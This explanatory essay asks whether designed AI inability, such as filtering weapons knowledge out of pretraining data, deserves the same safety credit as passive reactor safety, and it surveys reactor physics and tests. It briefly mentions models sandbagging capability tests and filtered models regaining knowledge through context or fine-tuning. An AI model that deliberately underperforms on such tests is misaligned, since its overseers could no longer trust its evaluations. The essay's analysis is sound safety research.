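# Does designed AI inability rest on anything like the physical laws behind passive reactor safety?

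## What is being compared, and what exactly is the argument?

In nuclear engineering, passive safety is protection that works through natural forces or stored energy, without outside power or action by an operator. In artificial intelligence (AI), designed inability means that a developer has deliberately kept a model from having some dangerous capability, for instance by leaving texts on biological weapons out of the training data. Both are meant to provide safety that does not depend on a person or a machine doing the right thing at the moment of danger. Nuclear regulators already let passive features count when they judge whether a plant is safe enough. One objection to treating designed inability the same way is that passive safety relies on forces such as gravity, which nobody can switch off, whereas a model may work out, look up or later learn what its developer left out.

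### Active, passive and inherent safety

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying, and something has to carry this decay heat away. Engineers long used words such as "passive" and "inherent" inconsistently for ways of handling such hazards, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear technology, convened specialists to agree on descriptions. The resulting report, *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), distinguishes active from passive systems by whether they rely on outside power, signals or forces.

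An electric pump that drives water through the core is an active system, and it stops working when the electricity fails. A passive system relies instead on natural laws, the properties of materials and energy stored inside it. In one of the IAEA's examples, a heat exchanger sits in a pool of water. The reactor's own heat sets the fluid moving, and the circulation carries the decay heat into the pool.

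Inherent safety means that the designer has eliminated a hazard through the choice of materials or design concept. A plant that contains no combustible materials is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens during an accident. The IAEA text describes this as "conclusive, or deterministic safety, not probabilistic safety". Passive safety falls short of that standard because passive equipment can still break or be sabotaged. No whole power plant meets the standard either. To be called "inherently safe" without qualification, a plant would have to eliminate radioactive fission products and their decay heat, excess reactivity (the margin that can let a chain reaction surge), and the energy that heat, pressure and chemical reactions can release. The specialists thought this impossible at practical sizes and advised against using the phrase for an entire reactor.

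Others use "inherently safe" more loosely than the IAEA does. The European Nuclear Society applies it to cooling by gravity circulation because "gravity is always available". By the IAEA's definitions such cooling is passive, because the heat is still there and a natural force removes it.

Passivity also comes in degrees. In the most passive components, such as the metal cladding around the fuel, nothing moves. In the least passive systems, a battery-powered valve opens on a signal, and gravity then drives the process. The specialists first considered defining "passive" as "no moving parts", but that would have required exceptions for parts such as rupture discs and check valves, so they settled on "no external inputs". They also warned that the word suggests "superior performance that cannot be accepted without evaluation and justification".

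### Credit, safety cases and inability arguments

Credit is how far a regulator or reviewer lets the argument that a system is safe enough rely on a given safety feature. Suppose a plant has a pump and a raised tank that drains into the core by gravity. If the regulator credits the pump, the designer's accident analysis may assume that the pump runs. Otherwise, the designer has to show that the core stays cool without the pump.

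Part 53 of the US nuclear regulations (eCFR) requires designers to assign each safety function to some combination of human action, automation, active features, passive features and inherent characteristics. In the passive plants that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered in the 1990s, the safety systems "rely exclusively on natural forces", such as density differences, gravity and stored energy, to inject water and cool the core and containment, according to the NRC's *Policy Issues Analysis and Recommendations Pertaining to Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* (1995). The commission's staff were cautious about such systems because operating experience was limited and the driving forces were weak, as they explained in a 1994 policy paper summarised in the NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*.

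Developers often make such an argument in a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective in their illustrative case for an AI system is to keep the yearly probability of an event killing a thousand or more people below one in ten million. The scope includes a buffer for a year of improvement in prompting and supporting software, plus additional training using over 10 percent of the computation of the original run. Beyond the buffer, the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one. The format comes from older industries, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear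 industry in 1965.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to AI developers into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system cannot cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it cannot do so given the restrictions placed on it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could cause the outcome but reliably will not. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

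The inability argument is the simplest of these to state, but its requirements are demanding. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways users or the system itself could cause the catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then devises proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans either. The system must fail these tasks even after developers train it specifically to do them. Developers must also show that such training reliably draws out whatever ability exists, that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers, and that the system will stay incapable even as it learns or as others modify it during deployment. Much of the dispute over designed inability is about this last requirement.

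*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the pattern to cyberattacks. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Below that is a specific danger, for example that a person without technical training could use the system to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Practice break-in exercises serve as a proxy for that danger, and the system's scores on them are the evidence. Inability here means that the system is not capable "even absent any safeguards". The paper adds that the safety case for an open model needs more foresight, because others can copy and redistribute the model after release, so nobody can effectively take it offline. This also affects the buffer in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, because once the model's parameters are public, its developer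 can no longer stop anyone from training past the buffer.

### Inability found by testing and inability by design

Most inability arguments so far concern models that are not capable enough to do the harm. The developer tested for the capability and did not find it, rather than designing the model to lack it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes this as the argument people implicitly make whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute's staff think it is good enough for systems of low capability. They think confidence should fall as scores approach the danger threshold, because it becomes less certain that the tests capture the real danger, that the threshold is in the right place, or that the model is not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

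AI assurance also lacks an explanation of why a system should be safe. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, describes current assurance as searching for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it, and favours systems with stronger theoretical reasons to expect safety. Feakins and colleagues make a sharper complaint with an example from aviation. They argue that an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a record of test planes that did not crash is only one part of the case. They would like AI safety cases to include such decisions, for example a change in how developers train a model so as to limit its capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

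Such a change happens during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which adjusts a language model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) as it predicts a huge body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Loss measures how badly the model predicts them. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller body of text. A model's "knowledge" of virology can be measured by its loss on virology texts or by how well it answers questions about virology.

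Developers can produce an inability by keeping knowledge out of a model during pretraining or by removing it afterward. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used a classifier to pick out harmful text about CBRN weapons and pretrained models from scratch on what remained. Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge and tries to remove it. Developers have reason to filter early partly because later removal has worked poorly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a capability that already exists in a base model as extremely hard to remove. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, shows the appeal of designed inability most clearly. Users can talk or train a model out of refusing dangerous requests, but a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help even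 then.

Unlike someone who only tests an AI system, someone who designs an inability into it has a reason to expect a poor score before the test is run. Testing is still necessary because a filter can miss things. But any confidence that the inability extends beyond the tests actually run would have to rest on that reason.

### The argument

The analogy between designed AI inability and passive reactor safety is tempting because of how safety engineers rank protective measures. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guideline for writers of safety standards, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions. Built-in measures come first, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), because they are likely to remain effective, while guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. The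 paper puts data filtering at the top of its own list for AI because it resembles inherently safe design, but adds that the value of filtering depends on whether it reliably and demonstrably reduces risk in practice.

AI researchers have borrowed from safety engineering before. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) brought "inherently safe design", defined as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it, into machine learning. It applied the idea to interpretable models and the choice of input variables, not to dangerous knowledge. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws directly on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster to argue that adding safety devices to an unsafe design is not enough. It proposes that developers build a model's values into the training that makes it intelligent, which is meant to make models better behaved rather than ignorant.

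No author seems to have set out the opposing argument in full. The version below is a reconstruction.

1. Passive safety earns credit because it depends on well-characterised physical laws.
2. Designed inability depends on a model not having learned certain knowledge.
3. Inference, supplied documents or fine-tuning can undo that absence.
4. No comparably well-characterised law determines when, or at what cost, the absence gives way.

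Conclusion: designed inability does not deserve the same credit as passive safety.

The argument needs its fourth premise because passive cooling can fail too, for example when a pipe is blocked or a valve sticks. Regulators may still credit it if engineers can say in advance which conditions defeat it and how large the margins are. If someone could do the same for a filtered model, the possibility of restoring the knowledge would not by itself settle whether the comparison holds. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which compares the two fields, supports the premise. It lists among their differences that the failure probability of AI safety mechanisms is harder to assess, and that reactors and their accidents fall into fewer types. But it describes the difficulty of assessment in 2024, which research on the regularities of learning could reduce.

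Each premise depends on different evidence. The first depends on how physical laws keep a reactor safe, and how much of a passive system's performance comes from engineering and upkeep instead. The second depends on how developers make a model lack knowledge and how anyone checks that the knowledge is really missing. The third depends on whether a model can infer or look up what its training left out, and how much of it fine-tuning restores. The fourth depends on whether any laws of learning could play the role that physical laws play in a reactor. People who would keep the analogy can reply by accepting much of this evidence and disputing what follows from it.

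How the third premise applies depends on who holds the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, supports part of the premise by reporting that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in their context, for instance through a search tool. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse to attach the search tool and can forbid fine-tuning. But it is then making a control argument rather than an inability argument, in the terms of Clymer and colleagues, and any added safety should be credited to the restrictions. For an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can modify, the inability has to hold up without such restrictions.

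The argument compares designed inability with passive safety, though data filtering looks most like inherent safety, since it tries to remove a hazard rather than just manage it. Data filtering would do badly by that standard, because the IAEA definition requires that no internal or external change can bring the danger back, and the third premise describes three such changes. Passive safety is a more generous benchmark because it allows for failure and is judged by how unlikely failure is. The conclusion is also modest, since it is only that designed inability should not get the same credit as passive cooling, and it could still get a good deal.

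## How do physical laws keep a reactor safe, and why do they earn trust?

A reactor's heat comes from the chain reaction and from radioactive decay. While the chain reaction runs, a disturbance can push the power up faster than the coolant can carry the heat off, but Doppler feedback limits the power. After the chain reaction stops, decay heat remains, starting at about 6 percent of full power and falling to less than 1 percent a day later. Natural circulation carries heat away from the core, and gravity injection replaces water that the core has lost.

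### Hot fuel captures more neutrons

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. The chain reaction holds steady if, on average, exactly one of them splits another nucleus. Engineers call the average number that do so $k$ and define reactivity as $\rho = (k-1)/k$. At zero reactivity the power is constant, above zero it grows, and below zero it dies away. Reactivity values are small, so engineers measure them in hundred-thousandths, called pcm ("per cent mille"). A $k$ of 1.003 is a reactivity of about 300 pcm.

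Most of the uranium in ordinary fuel is uranium-238, which seldom splits but captures neutrons. Fission releases fast neutrons, which slow down by colliding with light atoms, such as the hydrogen in water. As they slow, they pass through narrow bands of energy, called resonances, in which uranium-238 captures neutrons very strongly. Only neutrons that get past these bands can split uranium-235 efficiently.

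Heating the fuel widens the bands of neutron speed, called resonances, in which it readily captures neutrons. Capture depends on the neutron's speed relative to the nucleus, and nuclei vibrate faster in hot fuel. A neutron slightly too fast or too slow to be captured in cold fuel may therefore be captured in hot fuel, where the motion of a nucleus can make up the difference. Each resonance becomes wider and lower, while the area under it stays the same. Total capture still rises, because the fuel already captures almost every neutron near the peak of a resonance. Lowering the peak loses very little capture, while the wider edges catch neutrons that would otherwise have got through. The NRC glossary entry *Fuel temperature coefficient of reactivity* describes the effect as a physical property of the fuel material that stabilises the reactor.

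The response is immediate because fission fragments stop inside the fuel and leave most of their energy there, so the fuel gets hotter before any of that heat reaches the coolant. The response requires no sensor or signal.

As an illustration with round numbers, take a Doppler coefficient of −3 pcm per kelvin, and suppose that a control rod slips partly out of the core and adds 300 pcm. The power climbs and the fuel warms, and every kelvin takes away 3 pcm. Once the fuel is 100 K hotter, the added reactivity is gone:

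$$300 - 3 \times 100 = 0$$

The power then stops climbing, but it stays above its starting level because the fuel has to remain 100 K hotter to hold the balance. Doppler feedback alone therefore limits the power but does not shut the reactor down. When the fuel cools, uranium-238 captures fewer neutrons and the reactivity rises again, which matters in some of the tests described below.

The coefficient changes as the fuel ages. *Neutronic Analysis on Potential Accident Tolerant Fuel-Cladding Combination U$_3$Si$_2$-FeCrAl* (2017) calculates that the coefficient of one experimental fuel is negative throughout and that the feedback strengthens with use, because the rising proportion of uranium-238 to fissile atoms makes the coefficient more negative.

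### Heat that moves its own coolant

Natural circulation needs a loop of pipe with a heat source at the bottom and a cooler higher up. Water warmed by the core expands and becomes lighter than the water coming down from the cooler. The heavier column sinks and pushes the lighter one up. If the cooler stands a height $H$ above the core, the driving pressure is

$$\Delta p_{\text{drive}} = \rho_w\, g\, \beta\, H\, \Delta T$$

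where $\rho_w$ is the density of the water, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, $\beta$ the fraction by which water expands per degree, and $\Delta T$ the temperature difference between the hot and cold columns. Friction opposes the flow, and in turbulent flow it grows roughly with the square of the mass flow $W$:

$$\Delta p_{\text{friction}} = R\,W^2$$

Here $R$ stands for the resistance of all the pipes, bends and fuel channels. The temperature difference depends on the flow as well, since the same heat $Q$ warms a slow stream more than a fast one. With $c$ for the heat capacity of water, $\Delta T = Q/(Wc)$. In steady flow the two pressures are equal, and substituting for $\Delta T$ gives

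$$W^3 = \frac{\rho_w\, g\, \beta\, H}{R\,c}\; Q$$

The flow therefore grows with the cube root of the heat, without anyone having to adjust it. If decay heat falls eightfold, as it does within about a day of shutdown, the flow only halves, and the temperature difference shrinks to a quarter.

The result assumes steady flow, liquid water and a constant $R$. In slow, smooth flow, friction grows with $W$ rather than $W^2$, so the flow varies as the square root of the heat, and an eightfold fall in heat cuts the flow by a factor of about 2.8. Boiling changes the balance more, because steam is much lighter than water.

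The pressure that drives natural circulation is also small. If the hot column is 60 kg per cubic metre lighter than the cold one and both are 10 metres tall, the driving pressure is about 6 kilopascals, or 6 percent of atmospheric pressure. The main pumps of a large water-cooled reactor supply roughly a hundred times as much. For this reason, IAEA's *Natural circulation in water cooled nuclear power plants* (2005) calls for careful design and analysis of such systems. A loop can deliver too little flow even when nothing in it has broken, which engineers call functional failure.

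### Water from a raised tank

Natural circulation is of little use if a pipe breaks and the water drains out. A tank above the core can refill it without a pump, provided that the pressure at the bottom of the tank's pipe exceeds the pressure in the reactor:

$$p_{\text{tank}} + \rho_w\, g\, h > p_{\text{reactor}}$$

Ten metres of water add only about one atmosphere of pressure, while a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, runs at about 150. For gravity to push water in against full pressure, the tank would have to stand about 1,500 metres above the core. The reactor must therefore lose pressure, through the break itself or through valves that vent steam, before water from the tank can reach the core.

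Designers cover the interval with other equipment. IAEA's *Passive Safety Systems and Natural Circulation in Water Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* describes tanks that engineers pressurise in advance with gas, which drives the water in, and elevated make-up tanks that feed the core through a natural-circulation loop. Gravity injection also needs a check valve to swing open or a battery-powered valve to start the flow, which puts it in the two least passive of the IAEA's four categories. Gravity will always act in an emergency, but the plant must still reach low pressure and have the valve open before the water can flow in.

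### Tests on working reactors

The TRIGA research reactor came out of a workshop in San Diego in the summer of 1956, at the newly founded company General Atomic. The physicist Edward Teller led the group, which included Freeman Dyson. In a 1998 recording, Web of Stories' *Building a safe reactor at General Atomics*, Dyson recalls that Teller wanted a reactor so safe that you could "let a crowd of school children into the control room" and they could do no harm, whatever they did.

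Dyson's answer was to put some of the neutron-slowing hydrogen inside the fuel, as zirconium hydride mixed with the uranium. According to a blog post at Scientific American, about half the hydrogen is in the fuel and the rest is in the surrounding water. When the power jumps, the hydrogen in the fuel heats up with the uranium, but the water stays cold for a while. In Web of Stories' *How the warm neutron principle works*, Dyson says the hydrogen heats within a microsecond. Neutrons that collide with hot hydrogen stay warm, and warm neutrons are less likely to split uranium. More of them escape into the cold water, which absorbs them, and the chain reaction dies down.

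General Atomic demonstrated this before an audience, with the physicist Niels Bohr pushing the button. Compressed air threw the controls out of the core, and the power rose to 1,000 megawatts within a millisecond. Within two milliseconds the reactor had shut itself down, and it then settled at about 1 megawatt, its design power. Dyson remembers the peak as a million times the design power, but his own figures make it a thousand times. He says the shutdown came about "just by the laws of physics, not by any kind of engineering". That is true of the shutdown itself, but it depended on the composition of the fuel, which the chemist Massoud Simnad had to develop.

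A later study, *Characterization of the TRIGA Mark II reactor full-power steady state* (2015), shows how much the composition matters. It simulates the feedback in a TRIGA and reports it in dollars, a unit of reactivity. At one dollar, the chain reaction can sustain itself on the neutrons that fission releases instantly, without the small share that emerge seconds later. Heating the fuel to its full-power temperature lowers reactivity by about 1.36 dollars. The uranium accounts for only 0.20 of that, and most of the rest comes from the zirconium hydride. Hot uranium-238 removes 0.41 dollars, but hot uranium-235 adds back 0.17. Doppler feedback is therefore the smaller part of what stops the pulse in a TRIGA.

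TRIGA is a small research machine, whereas the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho with a thermal power of 62.5 megawatts, also generated electricity. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes in detail two tests that EBR-II's operators ran from full power on 3 April 1986. In one, they cut the power to the pumps that drive sodium through the core. Losing the pumps would normally trigger a scram, the rapid automatic insertion of control rods, so they bypassed the scrams that respond to lost flow. In the other, they stopped the flow that carries heat from the sodium pool to the steam generator. In both tests the reactor shut itself down without damage.

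Doppler feedback played only a small part here too. As the sodium grew hotter, the core and its supporting structure expanded, and more neutrons leaked out between the fuel atoms. In the test that removed the heat sink, power had fallen to zero by the time the sodium entering the core had warmed by about 42 °C. Planchon and colleagues calculate the same figure. Going from full power to zero adds 0.30 dollars of reactivity, and each degree Fahrenheit of warming at the inlet removes 0.004 dollars, so 75 °F (42 °C) of warming cancels the addition.

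A strong Doppler effect would have made this harder. EBR-II's metal fuel conducts heat well and runs relatively cool, so little Doppler reactivity returns as the power falls. Uranium oxide, the usual fuel in power reactors, runs hotter, so more reactivity returns, and Planchon and colleagues expect a much less favourable response from it in these accidents. Whether a feedback helps therefore depends on the accident as well as on the feedback's sign and size.

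The predicted peak temperature in the loss-of-flow test also depended on how quickly the pumps ran down. For a rundown of 300 seconds, the team predicted that the cladding of the hottest fuel would reach 672 °C, with uncertainties included. For a simulated station blackout with a rundown of about 95 seconds, they predicted 802 °C, above the normal limit of 715 °C. Before running that test, they justified a higher limit with furnace experiments and by keeping fuel hot in the reactor until it failed. They had also worked up to full power through a series of 19 loss-of-flow tests. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* reports good agreement between predictions and measurements for the early tests, run at reduced power in May 1985. The temperatures measured in the final tests were also close to the predictions.

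During the tests, EBR-II's operators backed up the physics with other safeguards. They installed a special scram that would fire on high temperature, and they disconnected the motors that move the control rods, because a rod pulled out during the test could "easily overpower the reactivity feedbacks". Their analysis also showed that at high power a much faster loss of the pumps would have required the backup scram. The tests showed that EBR-II could survive two severe accidents unaided, but not that it met Teller's standard of surviving anything its operators might do.

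China's HTR-PM is much larger. Helium cools its two reactor modules, and the fuel is graphite spheres about the size of a billiard ball, each holding thousands of coated uranium particles. Engineers from Tsinghua University tested one module on 13 August 2023 and the other on 1 September, according to the news site IFLScience, and published the results in July 2024. With each module producing 200 megawatts of heat, they switched off the power to the helium blower and the feedwater pump. According to Duckett's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, they then tracked the temperatures for 50 hours. The peak was around 900 °C, far below the 1,620 °C that the fuel particles can withstand.

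Earlier tests of this kind had used much smaller reactors, and size matters because heat from the middle of a solid core has to travel outward through everything around it. At a given power density, the temperature difference between centre and edge grows with the square of the radius, so doubling the radius quadruples the difference. Designers therefore limit both the width of the core and its power density so that conduction, radiation and natural circulation can remove the heat. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives the HTR-PM's power density as about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, a thirtieth of that in a commercial pressurised-water reactor.

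Some coverage overstated what the tests showed. The German reactor-safety organisation GRS points out in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* that losing power triggered a scram, which inserted the control rods. The tests therefore demonstrated passive removal of decay heat but not a shutdown without rods. GRS also lists accidents the tests did not cover, such as water leaking from the steam generator into the core, which would raise reactivity.

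Japan's HTTR, a smaller helium-cooled test reactor, underwent a safety test on 27 and 28 March 2024, starting from its full power of 30 megawatts. According to *Success of Safety Demonstration Test in HTTR* (2024), from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the operators stopped all the helium circulators and prevented the control rods from going in. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that the power fell almost to zero within fifteen minutes. About fourteen hours later it rose again, because the core had cooled and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had partly decayed. It settled at about 1.2 percent of full power, with the fuel at around 800 °C. According to the NEA, the nuclear agency of the OECD countries, the vessel-cooling system was running during this test. The operators had switched it off only in a test from 9 megawatts.

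### Why these laws earn trust

A control rod could have overcome the feedback in EBR-II, but the engineers knew this beforehand because both effects are amounts of reactivity, so they could subtract one from the other. Four properties of the underlying laws make this kind of calculation possible, and designed inability can be judged against the same properties.

The laws do not change after a plant begins operating. An operator can drain a loop, block a pipe or load different fuel, but cannot alter how uranium-238 responds to heat or how strongly gravity pulls on water. The quantities in the equations do change, because the fuel's Doppler coefficient drifts as it ages and deposits can raise the resistance $R$ in a cooling loop. Since the same equations still apply, engineers can inspect the plant, find the new values and calculate how the safety margin has changed, without retesting the laws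 themselves.

These laws also follow from theory that has support far outside nuclear engineering. Before anyone had built a reactor, physicists knew from the light of hot gases that moving atoms broaden a resonance, and the cube-root law can be derived from just gravity, thermal expansion, friction and the conservation of energy. An engineer with a new design therefore starts with a great deal of evidence that doesn't depend on that design. Engineers can also use the theory to work out where a law stops applying, for example when the water in a loop begins to boil. A curve fitted to one set of pipes would give them no way to judge how far to trust it in another.

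Engineers know the parameters to within a stated error. The simulated temperature coefficient of the TRIGA is −0.01072 dollars per degree, with an uncertainty of 0.00047, or about 4 percent. Shortly before the final tests at EBR-II, the operators measured the reactor's response to small changes in flow and inlet temperature and checked it against the values behind their predictions. But Little, Eich and Chao (1991) note that the Doppler coefficient cannot be measured directly in operating water-cooled reactors, so they calculated it from nuclear data for simplified fuel cells. Trust in such a value rests on the calculation and the measurements behind the nuclear data, which are weaker evidence than a measurement from the plant itself.

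Finally, tests on small models carry over to full-size plants through dimensionless groups, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel. Writing friction in the circulation loop as $\tfrac{1}{2}K\rho_w v^2$, with $v$ for the speed of the water and $K$ for a pure number that describes the loop's resistance, and setting it equal to the driving pressure gives

$$\frac{g\,\beta\,\Delta T\,H}{v^2} = \frac{K}{2}$$

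The left side is a dimensionless group, the Richardson number, which compares buoyancy with the motion of the fluid. If engineers build a model a quarter as tall as the real loop, with the same $K$, the same fluid and the same temperature difference, the water will move at half the speed over a quarter of the distance, so an hour in the model corresponds to two hours in the plant. The IAEA's 2005 volume devotes one annex to this method and another to experiments at the APEX test facility on the passive systems of the AP600 and AP1000 reactors. AI researchers also use "scaling laws" to predict a model's loss from its size, data and computation, but those are regularities found by measurement, while the groups in a cooling loop are derived from the equations of motion.

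No scale model reproduces every dimensionless group at once. A small vessel has more surface for its volume than a large one, so it loses heat faster, and narrow pipes resist flow differently from wide ones. Engineers match the groups that matter most for the accident they are studying and estimate the error from the rest. They also test at several scales and compare the results with computer codes. Before the HTR-PM repeated at 200 megawatts what much smaller reactors had shown, engineers knew which quantities they had to limit for the result to carry over.

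## Does passive safety rest on physics alone?

The first premise of the argument against designed inability is that passive safety earns credit because it depends on well-characterised physical laws. Buoyancy and gravity are dependable enough for this premise. But the law of natural circulation only determines how much water flows through a loop of a given height and resistance, carrying a given amount of heat to a working cooler. If deposits narrow the pipes or the cooler runs hotter than the designers assumed, less water will flow and the fuel may overheat, even though the law still holds.

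### How a loop falls short with nothing broken

Any loop with a heat source and a heat sink will develop natural circulation, according to the IAEA's *Progress in Methodologies for the Assessment of Passive Safety System Reliability in Advanced Reactors* (2014). The flow may still be too small to cool the fuel. It can also oscillate, or steam can blanket the hot surfaces and cut off heat transfer.

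In some geometries, even the start of the flow is uncertain. In *Simulation of Single-Phase Natural Circulation within the BEPU Framework*, Huang, Perez and colleagues (2024) modelled a loop of liquid sodium with the heater on one horizontal pipe and the cooler on the other. The two vertical pipes are mirror images, so neither column of sodium is heavier until something upsets the balance. The simulated flow needed some numerical noise to begin.

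Once the water is moving, friction limits it. In the cube-root formula for natural circulation, the flow varies with the inverse cube root of the resistance, so doubling the resistance cuts the flow by about 21 percent:

$$\frac{W_{\text{new}}}{W_{\text{old}}} = 2^{-1/3} \approx 0.79$$

The water then warms by about 26 percent more as it passes through the core. A loop therefore tolerates gradual fouling fairly well, as long as the designer left that much margin.

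Trapped gas can do much more harm. In the earlier example of a 10-metre loop with a driving pressure of about 6 kilopascals, a pocket of gas filling some 60 centimetres of the cold pipe would cancel the cold column's extra weight and stop the flow. A main pump would force the water past it. In a condenser, where steam turns back into water, gas that does not condense stays behind and can block the flow, though designers can add vents to remove it. *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), from WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, lists such gases and small leaks among the effects that engineers can usually neglect but that could defeat a passive system.

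Weak forces also make ordinary parts less reliable. A check valve is a flap that lets water through in one direction. Engineers consider it very unlikely to stick when a pump pushes on it, but WENRA warns that this may not hold for the small pressure difference that natural circulation produces. The surroundings matter too. A system that releases heat to the outside air works less well when the air is hot, a fire can change the temperatures that drive the flow, and an earthquake can bend a pipe.

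All of these can cause functional failure. IRSN, the French public institute for nuclear safety, warns in *Considerations on the performance and reliability of passive safety systems* (2016) that such a failure can defeat several systems at once. Three identical loops protect a plant if a valve sticks in one of them, but they give much less protection if all three rely on weak circulation and the same hot surroundings weaken it further in each.

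### Counting the runs that miss the target

Risk analysts usually estimate a system's reliability from the failure records of its parts, such as pumps and valves. There are no such records for a physical effect such as a difference in density. According to another IAEA publication, the thermohydraulic principles behind many passive systems "until recently were considered as not being subject to any kind of failure". The agency's 2014 volume noted that risk studies of advanced reactors still counted only broken components.

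A European Union research project, Reliability Methods for Passive Safety Functions (RMPS), developed a method for assessing how reliable passive safety systems are. *Reliability methods for passive safety functions*, a summary from the EU's research-results service, CORDIS, lists three systems on which the team tried the method: the isolation condenser of a boiling-water reactor, a passive heat-removal system for a pressurised-water reactor, and the pressurised water tanks of the Russian-designed VVER-1000.

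The analysts begin by choosing one accident, such as a loss of all electrical power, because their result will hold only for that accident. They decide what counts as failure, for instance the fuel cladding exceeding a set temperature within 24 hours. They then build a thermal-hydraulic model, a computer program that calculates flows and temperatures throughout the plant, and list the inputs whose true values they do not know, such as friction, heat transfer and the starting temperature of the water. Each of these inputs gets a probability distribution. The computer draws a value for every input, runs the accident and repeats the process many times. If the cladding temperature in a run is $T$ and the limit is $T_{\text{limit}}$, that run fails when

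$$M = T_{\text{limit}} - T \le 0$$

and the estimated probability of functional failure is the number of failed runs divided by the number of runs $N$.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure this way takes many runs. If the true failure probability is $p$, the relative error of the estimate after $N$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$. Measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10 percent would take about 100 million runs, and one run can take hours. Analysts can instead fit a simple formula to a modest number of full runs and sample the formula, but this adds the formula's own error.

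Finally, the analysts add functional failure to the event tree, a branching diagram of what may work or fail after an accident begins. For example, if broken parts disable a single loop once in 10,000 demands and functional failure does so once in 1,000, the loop fails about 11 times in 10,000 demands. A study that counted only broken parts would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of eleven.

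### An isolation condenser in numbers

A recent study shows how both the physics and the equipment contribute to the risk of failure. *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems* (Galushin, Trundle and colleagues, 2026) examines the isolation condenser of the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor designed by GE Hitachi. The condenser has three loops, any one of which can remove enough heat. In each loop, steam rises from the reactor into heat exchangers that sit in a pool of water above the containment. The steam condenses there, the water drains back into the reactor by gravity, and the pool slowly boils away.

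A loop starts only if one of two return valves opens. The valves have different designs so that one fault is less likely to disable both, and one of them opens by itself if its nitrogen supply fails. Other valves, on the pipes to and from the reactor, close if instruments detect a leak, so a false signal can shut down a healthy loop.

The team ran 93 simulations of a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown) followed by condenser cooling. The hottest cladding reached about 296 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, against a limit of 1,204 °C. None of the runs failed, and every statistical model the team fitted to the results gave a failure probability of effectively zero.

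How much of that comes from the runs themselves? If nothing is assumed about the shape of the distribution, 93 successes in a row show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3 percent, because

$$(1 - 0.032)^{93} \approx 0.05$$

The much stronger result depends on the gap of roughly 900 °C between prediction and limit, and on the assumption that the model includes everything that could close it. The study left out trapped gas, unstable circulation and interactions between parallel loops, which are among the main reasons natural circulation can underperform. Galushin and colleagues therefore rejected zero as a realistic failure probability. They chose one in ten million by judgement, partly because it was close to the probability of the least likely equipment fault in their risk model, the internal rupture of a solenoid valve.

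With that figure included, the probability that the whole condenser is unavailable came to about 2.5 in ten million. Nearly all of it comes from equipment and upkeep:

| What disables the condenser | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| False signals close two loops while the third is out for maintenance | 56.6% |
| False signals close all three loops | 25.0% |
| A shared fault disables all the heat exchangers | 15.7% |

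Failure of natural circulation contributed about 0.0016 percent per loop to the estimated frequency of core damage. Making that failure a hundred times more likely raised the estimate by only 0.6 percent.

Those small figures depend on the assumption that circulation fails independently in each loop, which IRSN's warning about shared phenomena calls into question. If there were a one in ten million probability of a single cause stopping the flow in all three loops, the condenser's unavailability would rise by about 40 percent.

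The ESBWR, a larger reactor design, has an isolation condenser that works by the same physics, but its estimated failure probability is 2.1 in a thousand, more than 8,000 times the BWRX-300 figure. According to Galushin and colleagues, this is because the ESBWR needs two of its four loops to work, while the BWRX-300 needs one of three, and because the ESBWR risk study assumed that loops would be out of service for testing or maintenance about twelve times as often. Neither factor concerns the physics of condensation or gravity.

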